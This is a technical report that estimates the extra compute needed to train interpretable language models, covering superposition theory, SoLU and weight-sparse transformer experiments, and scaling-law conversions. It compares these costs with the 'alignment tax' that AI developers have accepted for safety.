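# The cost of interpretable AI models compared with the safety costs AI developers have accepted

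## What is being compared and how the costs are measured

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model, including which concepts it has learned, where they are in the network and how they combine to produce an answer. Most researchers in the field examine models already trained in the ordinary way. Others change the training itself to make the finished model easier to understand. Such a model generally needs more computing power to reach a given level of ability, or is less able with the same amount of computing power. The choice matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available. Would a frontier developer accept these drawbacks for a more understandable model, judging by what it has already given up for safety?

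This report compares two quantities. The interpretability cost is the extra compute, money, time or lost capability that comes from making a model's internal workings understandable. The safety cost covers the same kinds of loss when they come from making a model safer or better behaved. The interpretability cost is roughly what developers would have to give up, which researchers estimate by experiment. The safety cost is roughly what developers have already given up, which has to be pieced together from what companies did. The two are in different units, and much of the difficulty lies in converting one into the other accurately.

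### Loss, compute and superposition

Nearly all large language models begin with pretraining. A developer feeds text to a neural network, which is essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. An algorithm changes these numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The network's average error in these predictions is called its loss, and lower is better. Later stages of training start from the pretrained network. One such stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings to steer the model towards better answers.

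Loss is an abstract number, but as training grows, it falls in a regular way and models' abilities tend to improve. Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier developer Anthropic, gives a made-up but typical example in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025): a model that cost $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

Researchers count training compute in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. They usually estimate it as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate and follows the common rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Under that rule, a model with 1 billion parameters trains on about 20 billion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs. Doubling the number of parameters also doubles the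 number of training tokens, so compute quadruples.

Language models are hard to interpret partly because few of their neurons, the basic units of a layer, seem to stand for a single concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Their leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting concepts share them.

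The activity of a layer with d neurons is a list of d numbers, or a point in a space of d dimensions. A concept (called a "feature" in the literature) can be represented by a direction in that space instead of by its own neuron. Only d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but if a little overlap is tolerable, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. The drawback is interference. When one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too, and the network has to filter out the noise. This works well only if most features are absent most of the time, which is plausible for language, since any given topic is missing from nearly all text.

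Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. In one experiment, they trained a network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The researchers also trained networks to compute the absolute value of features in superposition, which showed that networks can compute with such features as well as store them. They hypothesize that the networks people use in practice are noisy simulations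 of much larger, sparser ones.

That last step goes well beyond what toy networks can establish. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are common in such models, but other researchers have shown that they can also arise when a network has enough neurons for all its features. The cause matters because removing polysemanticity would take something away from the model if it is useful, whereas any part that is an accident of training might be removed with little loss.

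One of two broad approaches is to build a model that is interpretable by design, so that people can understand its parts without a separate decoding step. Barez and colleagues describe several methods, including forcing nearly all of the weights to be exactly zero (which makes the model "weight-sparse" rather than dense), limiting how many earlier tokens the model can draw on at once, and replacing the network's basic operations with more readable ones. Another method is to add a concept layer, which forces predictions through a list of concepts, many of them labelled in advance. Barez and colleagues stress that interpretability is a matter of degree, and that these models are easier to analyse but still not transparent.

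The alternative is post-hoc interpretation, which analyses an ordinary model after training. Its best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the model's internal activity as a small number of active features drawn from a much longer list. Elhage and colleagues noted that developers using this approach don't have to worry about damaging the model's performance, but they expected a massive engineering problem, because the decoder has to find features that training pushes the model to mix together. They also considered hybrids, in which a developer reduces superposition somewhat and decodes the rest. A fair comparison has to count both the costs that design methods add to the model itself and the cost of the separate project that post-hoc methods require.

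### The alignment tax

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers intend, and safety researchers call any extra cost this brings an "alignment tax". Wiktionary traces the term to a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco on 29 August 2019. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* likewise names Yudkowsky as the originator and Christiano as the populariser.

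Yudkowsky had made this kind of argument earlier, in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), which compares a careful project with one that cuts every corner. In the copy on the Alignment Forum, he claims that the careful project will need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. His support consists of analogies, such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch and NASA software that costs 100 times the usual amount per line, and a list of tasks a careful team would face. Two of these tasks are building new parts for transparency and monitoring, and doing without an enormous neural network wherever it would be too opaque to trust. An interpretability cost was therefore part of the idea early on, although nobody had measured it.

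According to the definition on the forum LessWrong, "tax" is a slightly misleading word, because the cost may be developer time, compute or weaker performance as well as money. The same page describes a range from no tax, where developers have no reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a maximal tax, where aligning the system makes it useless. Between these extremes, Christiano distinguishes two responses: developers can be willing to pay the tax, or researchers can reduce it until developers are willing.

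To say how large the tax is, one first has to say what kind it is. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had asked whether a safe system could keep up with its rivals in performance, in cost and in date of arrival. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the time when Leike led OpenAI's safety team, divides the costs along similar lines:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the same model.
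- A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and payments to the people who rate answers.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned well enough to release.

Interpretability costs fit the same scheme with little adjustment. A weight-sparse model that scores lower than its dense counterpart incurs a performance tax. If the developer trains it longer to make up the difference, the performance tax becomes a development tax.

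Leike also proposed a way to measure lost performance. If the aligned model does worse at some task and the developer makes up for it by using more compute each time the model runs, the tax is the extra compute as a percentage. One way to use the extra compute is best-of-n, in which the model produces n answers and the system keeps the best. If the model must always run best-of-2 to match its unaligned version, it uses twice the compute, which is a tax of 100%.

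Leike's next example overstates the tax. If the model needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, Leike multiplies 4 by 10% and puts the tax at 40%. A reader of *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* (2023), a LessWrong post that linked to the essay, noticed that this doesn't subtract the compute those tasks would have used anyway. The model uses four units of compute on a tenth of the tasks and one unit on the rest, an average of 1.3 units instead of 1, so the tax is 30%. In general, running best-of-n on a fraction f of tasks adds a tax of f × (n − 1). The ten-point difference matters because Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

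The method works only where extra attempts recover the lost ability. If a safety measure stops a model from answering some kind of question at all, a hundred attempts will not recover the answer. The amount a percentage tax adds also depends on the cost it applies to. Leike gives the example of alignment work that would take 1% of a new system's development cost before any tax. A 1,000% tax on that work would raise it to only 11% of the system's cost.

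### The compute multiplier

A more natural unit for pretraining is the "compute multiplier." Amodei calls an improvement a 2x multiplier if it lets a developer reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He says every frontier company regularly finds such improvements, often of about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x and occasionally about 10x. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a compute multiplier as a horizontal shift of the curve that relates performance to compute.

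A constraint that makes a model easier to interpret usually increases the training compute needed to reach a given loss. The compute multiplier k measures this increase. If a dense model reaches a certain loss with training compute C, the constrained model needs kC to reach the same loss. A k of 1 means no penalty, and a k of 2 means twice the training compute. Some technical papers use the inverse ratio. Karypis and colleagues, for instance, divide the baseline's compute by that of their new variant, so a figure above 1 means the variant needs less compute, and a method with k = 2 would score 0.5.

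Measuring k directly means training both kinds of model at several sizes and comparing the two curves. Often only a pair of losses at equal compute is on record, and then a conversion is necessary. Over a wide range, loss falls roughly as a power of compute:

L(C) = B × C^(−a)

Here B is a constant and a is a small positive number. Suppose the constrained model's loss is higher by a fraction g at every level of compute, so that its curve is (1 + g) × B × C^(−a). Setting its loss at kC equal to the dense model's loss at C gives

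(1 + g) × k^(−a) = 1, and therefore k = (1 + g)^(1/a).

Because a is small, the exponent 1/a is large, and a modest gap in loss corresponds to a substantial amount of compute. At a = 0.06, the exponent is nearly 17, so a 1% gap gives a k of about 1.18 and a 3% gap gives about 1.64.

Most other published estimates of the exponent are somewhat lower than 0.06. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which made these power laws famous, predicted about 0.054. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) collects exponents from the literature, nearly all of them around 0.05, and adds a fit of 0.044. The choice of exponent makes little difference when the gap is small but a large difference when the gap is big.

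| Gap in loss | k at a = 0.044 | k at a = 0.054 | k at a = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| 3% | 1.96 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| 5% | 3.03 | 2.47 | 2.26 |
| 10% | 8.72 | 5.84 | 4.90 |

Text is partly unpredictable, so loss cannot fall to zero and the curve flattens towards a floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* includes a floor in its formula and gets an exponent of 0.065. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving the floor out can understate exponents by more than a factor of two. For small gaps, though, the errors in the conversion largely cancel. Suppose the true exponent is 0.12 and half of the model's loss is floor. A 1% gap in total loss is then a 2% gap in the part that training can still reduce, and 1.02^(1/0.12) is again about 1.18. The conversion depends on the local steepness of the curve, so the simple formula is reasonable near the sizes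 used to fit the exponent. It is less reasonable far beyond them, where the curve is flatter and the same percentage gap takes more compute to close.

The formula can be roughly checked against the work of Karypis and colleagues, who study a small change to the way a model represents word order. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, and a 1% gap in perplexity corresponds to a much smaller percentage gap in loss. The change lowered the perplexity of their 217-million-parameter model from 18.24 to 18.13, a drop of about 0.2% in loss. The formula converts this to a multiplier of 1.03. Their own curves give a multiplier between roughly 1.03 and 1.07, depending on model size, so the formula's estimate is at the low end of that range.

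Their experiment also shows how easily one could get k wrong. A multiplier can change with scale, and theirs fell from about 1.07 for the smallest model to 1.034 for the largest. Random variation between training runs also matters, because the formula magnifies any error in loss about 17 times. Karypis and colleagues tuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) separately for each method on all but the two largest models. Without this tuning, an experimenter may attribute to interpretability a penalty that comes from bad settings.

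Finally, k depends on how performance is measured. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the same filtered set of training text has a multiplier of 1.0 to 10.2, depending on the benchmark. Two models with equal loss can still differ in the abilities that customers pay for.

### One-off costs, running costs and who decides

A developer pays for pretraining once per model, however many people use it. Delays and most research effort are also one-off costs. A filter that checks every request adds a cost to every query, and over-refusal adds a cost each time a model declines a harmless request. Comparing these recurring costs with one-off costs requires knowing how heavily people use the model. If a developer spends as much compute on running a model as on training it, a 10% surcharge on every query costs the same as a k of 1.1. If running takes five times as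 much compute as training, the same surcharge costs as much as a k of 1.5.

Interpretability by design can add both one-off and recurring costs. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of model size, so a developer facing a k of 1.64 would make the model about 28% larger and train it on 28% more text. Each query would then cost about 28% more for as long as the model was in service. The developer could avoid this by keeping the model small and training it on still more text, but the training cost would then rise by more than a factor of k. Post-hoc interpretation is more flexible, because training a sparse autoencoder is a one-off expense and there is a recurring cost only if the developer also runs it on live traffic as a monitor.

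It also matters whether a company chose a cost or had it imposed. If a company voluntarily delays a release while its rivals carry on, that is some evidence of what it is willing to give up, whereas a delay required by law mainly shows that the company obeys the law. Imposed costs are also easier to bear when they fall on every competitor. Leike argues that companies in a highly competitive market cannot take on significant alignment taxes unless somebody enforces common standards. The distinction is not always clear, since a company may act voluntarily to head off regulation or a lawsuit. Companies also have mixed motives for the costs they choose. Training that makes a model better behaved often makes it more useful to customers too, and money that a company would have spent anyway on a better product is weak evidence of what it would spend only to understand its models.

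## Theory: why a network that is easy to interpret should need more compute

An interpretable network should need more compute for two separate reasons. Ordinary networks seem to save neurons by sharing them among concepts, so a network that shares less needs more neurons. This larger network is also badly suited to the chips developers use for training. Measurements of the extra compute usually include both effects, although better chips or software could reduce only the second.

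### The compression argument

*Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, argues that networks benefit from sharing neurons among concepts because most concepts are rare. For example, language models contain information about people with only modest public profiles. Such a person presumably comes up less than once in a million tokens, so a neuron reserved for that person would be idle nearly all the time. Sharing neurons avoids this waste, and the rarer the concepts are, the less they interfere with each other and the more of them each neuron can represent.

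The absolute-value experiment gives some idea of how many neurons superposition saves. Without superposition, a network needs two neurons to compute the absolute value of one feature. One responds when the feature is positive, the other when it is negative, and the network adds the results. A hundred features would take 200 neurons, but Elhage and colleagues gave a network only 40. When the features were always active, each neuron handled a single feature and most features had no neuron. As the researchers made the features rarer, more neurons handled several at once, and when each feature was active only 0.1% of the time, all the neurons handled several features.

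If ordinary networks are also compressed versions of larger ones, a developer who wants every neuron to have one meaning has to undo the compression by building and paying for the larger network.

Elhage and colleagues do not estimate how much larger the network would need to be, but later theory sets rough limits. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, constructed networks of width d (d neurons per layer) that emulate sparse circuits of width about d^1.5. In a sparse circuit, each unit reads from only a few others. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of problems, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. By these formulas, 10,000 neurons could emulate a circuit about a million units wide, but could not compute more than roughly 10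 million features. Both results leave out constant factors, so these numbers are rough. The results still show that computing with features takes far more neurons than storing them, because the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width.

### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues see three ways to deal with superposition: prevent it in training, decode it afterwards, or combine the two. They believe all three are "possible if one doesn't care about having a competitive model", but very difficult to do with a modern language model.

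In toy networks, a penalty on the total activity of the hidden layer is enough to remove superposition, though the loss rises because the network drops its less important features. Superposition also appeared and disappeared abruptly as the researchers varied how rare the features were, which suggests that every model may have some regime with no superposition. They expected that developers could reach this regime in real networks too, but that the networks would perform much worse.

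To decode a large language model after training, a developer would start with a table of the activity of millions of neurons over billions of tokens, and might have to expand that table a thousandfold or more. Nobody knows in advance how many features there are.

The hybrid approach should be easy to begin, because Elhage and colleagues expect that a developer could reduce superposition a little with essentially no effect on performance. Training tends to settle at the amount of superposition that minimises loss, and small changes near a minimum make almost no difference. By the same reasoning, doubling the reduction near the minimum makes the increase in loss about four times as large. A developer might therefore gain some interpretability with almost no loss of performance and still find full interpretability impractical.

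### The price of a zero

A network with 100 times as many neurons doesn't necessarily need 100 times as much compute, because most of the arithmetic is multiplying by weights, and a sparse circuit has few nonzero weights for its size. A neuron that detects whether two features are both present needs only two incoming weights, so m such neurons need about 2m. Adler and Shavit proved that a network doing this kind of task in superposition needs at least on the order of m log m parameters, so for such tasks superposition reduces the number of neurons but not the number of nonzero weights.

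*Circuits in Superposition*, a post on work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, also supports this view. It concludes that the number of small networks that fit inside a large one depends on their total parameter count, not their neuron count. Some of its mathematics was wrong because errors grew too fast from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives a revised construction.

The compute needed to run the larger network therefore depends heavily on whether the computer can skip zeros. Two layers of 10,000 neurons have 100 million weights between them, while two layers of a million neurons have a trillion, nearly all of them zero in a sparse circuit. If the computer processes zeros like any other number, the larger network needs 10,000 times as much compute. If it can skip them without extra work, the larger network may need little more than the compressed one.

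Current chips cannot skip zero weights without losing speed. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained models with as few as 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero, explain why in an appendix to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. A modern GPU, the type of chip on which developers train most large models, gets nearly all its speed from Tensor Cores, which multiply large rectangular blocks of numbers that the chip fetches from memory in bulk. Zeros scattered irregularly through a matrix break up these blocks. On an H100, an Nvidia GPU, the Tensor Cores perform about 989 trillion operations per second, against about 60 trillion for everything else on the chip.

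A developer can still run a sparse network on the Tensor Cores, but nearly all the multiplications will be by zero. The GPU's slower units can skip the zeros, but they run at about a sixteenth of the speed. Based on peak speeds alone, skipping zeros should be faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below 1%.

Training also limits how much compute sparse weights can save. Each step involves three large matrix multiplications: one to make the prediction, one to pass the error back through the network and one to work out how each weight should change. The last multiplies two dense matrices even when the weights are sparse. In an ordinary network, the three take about equal compute, so skipping zeros in the first two could save at most about two thirds. Gao and colleagues think approximations might reduce the compute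 needed for the third.

They are more pessimistic about chips. A chip designed for irregular zeros would have to carry each weight separately from memory to the right arithmetic circuit, and the wiring for this takes up space that a dense chip uses for more arithmetic circuits. They conclude that even purpose-built hardware could not match the efficiency of dense multiplication. The argument is convincing that dense multiplication would remain more efficient, but it doesn't estimate how small the gap could become, and it applies only to irregular zeros. Current GPUs can already exploit a regular pattern with two zeros in every group of four weights, but this can at most double the speed, and Gao and colleagues usually got less.

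Larger savings are possible when whole groups of neurons are inactive together. A mixture-of-experts model is divided into blocks called experts, and only a few run on each token. Neurons that deal with German, for instance, need not run on French text. Because each expert is dense, the Tensor Cores can process it at full speed. Elhage and colleagues also considered an extreme case in which a model uses compute only for active neurons. A developer could then split a neuron with several meanings into several neurons with one meaning each without using more compute, and superposition would probably no longer be the best arrangement.

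Superposition by itself implies that an interpretable network needs more neurons. It implies a large increase in compute only if the idle neurons and zero weights still use compute, which depends on the hardware and architecture. Gao and colleagues put the total for their method at 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a comparable dense model. Part of that increase comes from neither superposition nor the hardware and architecture. They report that many neurons stop responding during training, and they see considerable room for improvement.

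Researchers can separate these effects by counting compute in two ways, as Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) did in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*. They started with dense networks and gradually set weights to zero during training. If zeros require as much compute as other weights, a network that ends with 75% of its weights at zero under their schedule takes 4 times as much compute to train as a dense network with the same number of nonzero weights. If weights require no compute once they are set to zero, the calculated factor is about 2.1. The difference between the two factors is due to hardware that can't skip the zeros.

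### Three ways a cost can change with scale

Nobody has trained a frontier model to be interpretable by design and published the cost, so estimates come from small models. Extrapolating them to a large model depends on how the compute multiplier k changes with the dense model's training compute C.

In the most favourable case, interpretability takes a fixed F extra FLOPs whatever the size of the model, so k = 1 + F/C, which approaches 1 as C grows. Drawing up the list of concepts for a concept layer would be a fixed overhead if the same list worked for models of every size.

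A constant multiplier means that k is the same at every scale, so the extra cost grows in proportion to the cost of the training run. At k = 1.5, a developer pays an extra $500,000 on a $1 million training run and an extra $500 million on a $1 billion run.

The experiments of Frantar and colleagues fit this pattern. They trained 48 language models and 112 image models with 0% to 87.5% of the weights at zero. On a log-log plot of loss against the number of nonzero weights, the lines for different levels of sparsity were nearly parallel, so sparsity shifted the curve but barely changed its slope. *Q-Sparse* (2024) likewise concludes that the slope stays constant when neuron activity is sparse instead of the weights. Both projects aimed at efficiency, though, and the models of Frantar and colleagues kept at least an eighth of their weights. Gao and colleagues kept as few as a thousandth, and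 the lines might no longer be parallel at that level.

In the worst case, the interpretable model has a lower scaling exponent, so its loss falls more slowly as compute grows. Suppose that the dense model's loss is B × C^(−a) and the interpretable model's loss is B′ × C^(−a′), with a′ smaller than a, and that the two are equal at some compute C0. At a larger compute C, the interpretable model needs kC to match the dense one:

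B′ × (kC)^(−a′) = B × C^(−a)

Dividing by the same equation at C0, where k = 1, gives

(kC/C0)^(−a′) = (C/C0)^(−a), and therefore k = (C/C0)^(a/a′ − 1).

If a = 0.060 and a′ = 0.055, the exponent a/a′ − 1 is about 0.091. Over six orders of magnitude, say from a small experiment at 10^20 FLOPs to a large model at 10^26, k rises from 1 to 10^(6 × 0.091), or about 3.5. If there is already a penalty at C0, it is multiplied by this factor.

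The table below starts each case from the same measured penalty, k = 1.5 at 10^20 FLOPs.

| Dense model's training compute (FLOPs) | Fixed overhead | Constant multiplier | Worse exponent (0.055 against 0.060) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10^22 | 1.005 | 1.50 | 2.28 |
| 10^24 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.47 |
| 10^26 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 5.27 |

Theory gives some reason to fear the worst case. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) varied the amount of superposition in toy networks. With strong superposition, the loss fell in inverse proportion to the network's width, almost regardless of how common the different features were. With little superposition, how fast the loss fell depended on the feature frequencies. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss of a network without superposition falls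 roughly as width^(−(α − 1)). At α = 1.2, doubling the width would cut that network's loss by about 13%, compared with about 50% for a network with strong superposition.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell roughly as width^(−0.91), close to the prediction for strong superposition. This is suggestive, but they did not train a language model without superposition to see whether its curve would be flatter. Their exponents also relate loss to width, not compute. If adding neurons took little compute, a model without superposition could compensate by being wider.

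A compounding penalty has occurred before, for reasons unrelated to interpretability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, which processes text one token at a time. It reports exponents of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, after subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. The formula for k gives nearly the same increase. Going from 3.4 to 2.5 takes a Transformer about 27 times the compute, which should multiply the penalty by about 3.6, from 7.9 to about 28.5. The paper extrapolates to the compute available in 2017 and puts the penalty there at about 77.

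Most of the other changes they tested, such as different activation functions, behaved like constant multipliers. A worse exponent therefore seems possible but not typical. Its effect is also hard to extrapolate. Gundlach and colleagues' central estimate of the total efficiency gain over the LSTM by 2023 was 3,360 times, but it ranged from 485 to 35,860 times when they varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction.

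### Could an interpretable architecture be free?

None of this proves that an interpretable network must need more compute. The compression argument compares networks of one general design, and other designs may be both competitive and easy to understand. Elhage and colleagues considered this plausible and suggested mixture-of-experts models as one place to look.

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found a case in which small networks could be made easier to interpret without increasing their loss. They trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover 512 features from a compressed input. Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but differed greatly in how many of their neurons were monosemantic, meaning that they responded to only one feature. In the best case, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one such neuron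 each. They also produced highly monosemantic networks on purpose by starting training with every neuron biased towards being inactive. On a version of the absolute-value task, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss.

However, these networks had twice as many neurons as features, so the features had little need to share neurons. The experiment shows that some polysemanticity is an accident of training, which a developer can remove without extra compute or worse performance, but it doesn't show that the same is possible when a network has too few neurons to give each feature its own. Jermyn and colleagues note that adding neurons makes a network more monosemantic but takes more compute. When they tried to reduce that compute with a simple form of sparsity, the loss rose substantially.

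The best interpretable design cannot be better than the best possible design overall, so k is at least 1 relative to that ideal. But an interpretable design could still beat the best design developers have found so far. Its advantage might not last, because developers can also improve opaque models. Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging superposition to make training more efficient, which, if it works, would put a model without superposition further behind.

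To find out whether interpretable models scale with a worse exponent than ordinary ones, researchers would need matched training runs of both over several orders of magnitude of compute, with the degree of interpretability held constant. Small experiments are not enough to rule out a worse exponent. If two models start with the same loss and have exponents of 0.060 and 0.055, their losses differ by only 1.2% after a tenfold increase in compute and 2.3% after a hundredfold increase. Researchers would also have to check that the features had not moved somewhere harder to see, as Anthropic's researchers suspected had happened with SoLU, an activation function meant to discourage features from sharing neurons.

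A fair comparison has to account for both compute and tuning. Frantar and colleagues point out that if a developer trains a model for 100,000 steps and then removes half its weights, the result should be compared with a dense model half the size trained with the same total compute. That means about 200,000 steps, plus extra steps to match the compute used to remove the weights. But dense Transformers also have an advantage, because they have had years of tuning that a new design has not. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of SGD, a simple training algorithm that researchers long thought inherently worse than Adam for Transformers, until better settings nearly closed the gap.

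The most informative experiment would be to vary superposition directly in a real language model, as Liu and colleagues did in toy networks, and count the compute both with and without operations on zeros. If the scaling curves stayed parallel under both counts, the compute penalty would be a constant multiplier. If they diverged only when operations on zeros were counted, the growing penalty would come from the hardware, and a change of architecture might avoid it. If they diverged even without those operations, the growing penalty would come from giving up superposition itself, and different hardware could not remove it.

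## Training experiments that force models to be sparse

Several teams have trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones and compared them, though nobody has yet varied superposition directly in a large language model. The teams' results imply a compute multiplier k anywhere from just under 1 to 1,000. The range is wide mainly because the teams made different parts of the network sparse and set different standards for calling the result interpretable.

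### SoLU

A Transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and feedforward layers process each token separately. Anthropic made an early attempt to clarify the neurons in the feedforward layers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output. The usual formula treats each neuron separately. Their replacement, SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

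SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to the layer's neurons. Softmax converts that list into positive shares that add up to 1, with nearly all of the total going to the largest inputs. Neurons with large inputs therefore suppress the others, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature with its own neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, but a feature spread over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). This makes spreading features out less useful, which should push training towards giving each feature its own neuron.

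Used alone, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. At equal training tokens, k is therefore between 1/0.7 and 1/0.5, or about 1.4 to 2. The performance loss was greater in larger models, as it would be if SoLU had a worse scaling exponent. Elhage and colleagues thought it would be hard to persuade a company to spend millions of dollars more on an equivalent model, even if it were dramatically easier to understand.

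They then found that an extra LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a layer's activity to a standard size, removed the penalty. They trained this version at sizes from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), and each model performed as well as an ordinary model whose size was within 5% of its own. Training slowed by less than 1%.

To test interpretability, some of the researchers spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading passages that activated it strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, encouraging sparsity raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, which could be chance because only 60 neurons were sampled from each model. The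 researchers suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise.

The extra LayerNorm may also have undone part of what SoLU achieved. A feature spread thinly over many neurons comes out of SoLU very small, but LayerNorm scales it back up, so later layers can still use it. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this brought superposition back through the smaller activations. They also lost confidence in their test after publication, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several others when weakly active. The version with k near 1 is therefore weak evidence that models can be made interpretable without a penalty. The range of 1.4 to 2 may be closer to the penalty for reducing superposition, although the team didn't measure how much superposition plain SoLU removed.

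### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

SoLU leaves nearly all the connections between neurons in place, so even an interpretable neuron may take input from thousands of others. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI removed connections instead. They released their paper in November 2025 and presented it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026.

After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually lowered the permitted number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if it grew large enough, because the algorithm kept computing updates for every weight. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The team also set three quarters of the activations to zero at each point in the network. Most of the models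 had eight layers, and all trained on Python code that other OpenAI models had written.

The team wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable was defined as a set or a string.

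For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it alone. This search, which they call pruning, freezes as many individual nodes (neurons and the channels through which layers communicate) as it can at their average values while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15. The part that remains is the circuit, and its size is its number of connections. At equal pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in the dense one. Freezing only a circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on those nodes.

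Some circuits are small enough to draw in full. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a string has opened, another records which kind of quotation mark opened it, and an attention layer copies that record to the place where the string ends. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took roughly a day's work.

Gao and colleagues used one of these circuits to predict an error. The model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Tests confirmed this, and very long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, so studying the sparse model had revealed a weakness in ordinary ones.

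Even these models are only partly transparent. In the circuits for harder tasks, concepts are still spread across several nodes that also have other functions. The components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough that the researchers thought someone could understand the circuit without already knowing the task. The bracket circuit's channels have 283 such connections, and the researchers doubted that anyone could trace that circuit in the same way.

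#### The price and how it changes with size

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an equivalent dense model, both to train and to answer each query. At that rate, if a dense model cost $1 million to train, its sparse equivalent would cost $100 million to $1 billion.

Larger models improved the trade-off. When the researchers widened a model but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its loss fell and its circuits shrank. The extra width gives training more places to put each connection and leaves each neuron with fewer connections. But current chips also spend compute on the added zeros, so the improvement doesn't necessarily lower k.

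To study this, they trained models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights and up to about 1.9 billion weights in total. They have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so a developer who trained a sparse model for longer to match a dense one would lose some of the interpretability gained from sparsity. A k measured at equal loss could therefore understate the compute needed to match the dense model without losing interpretability.

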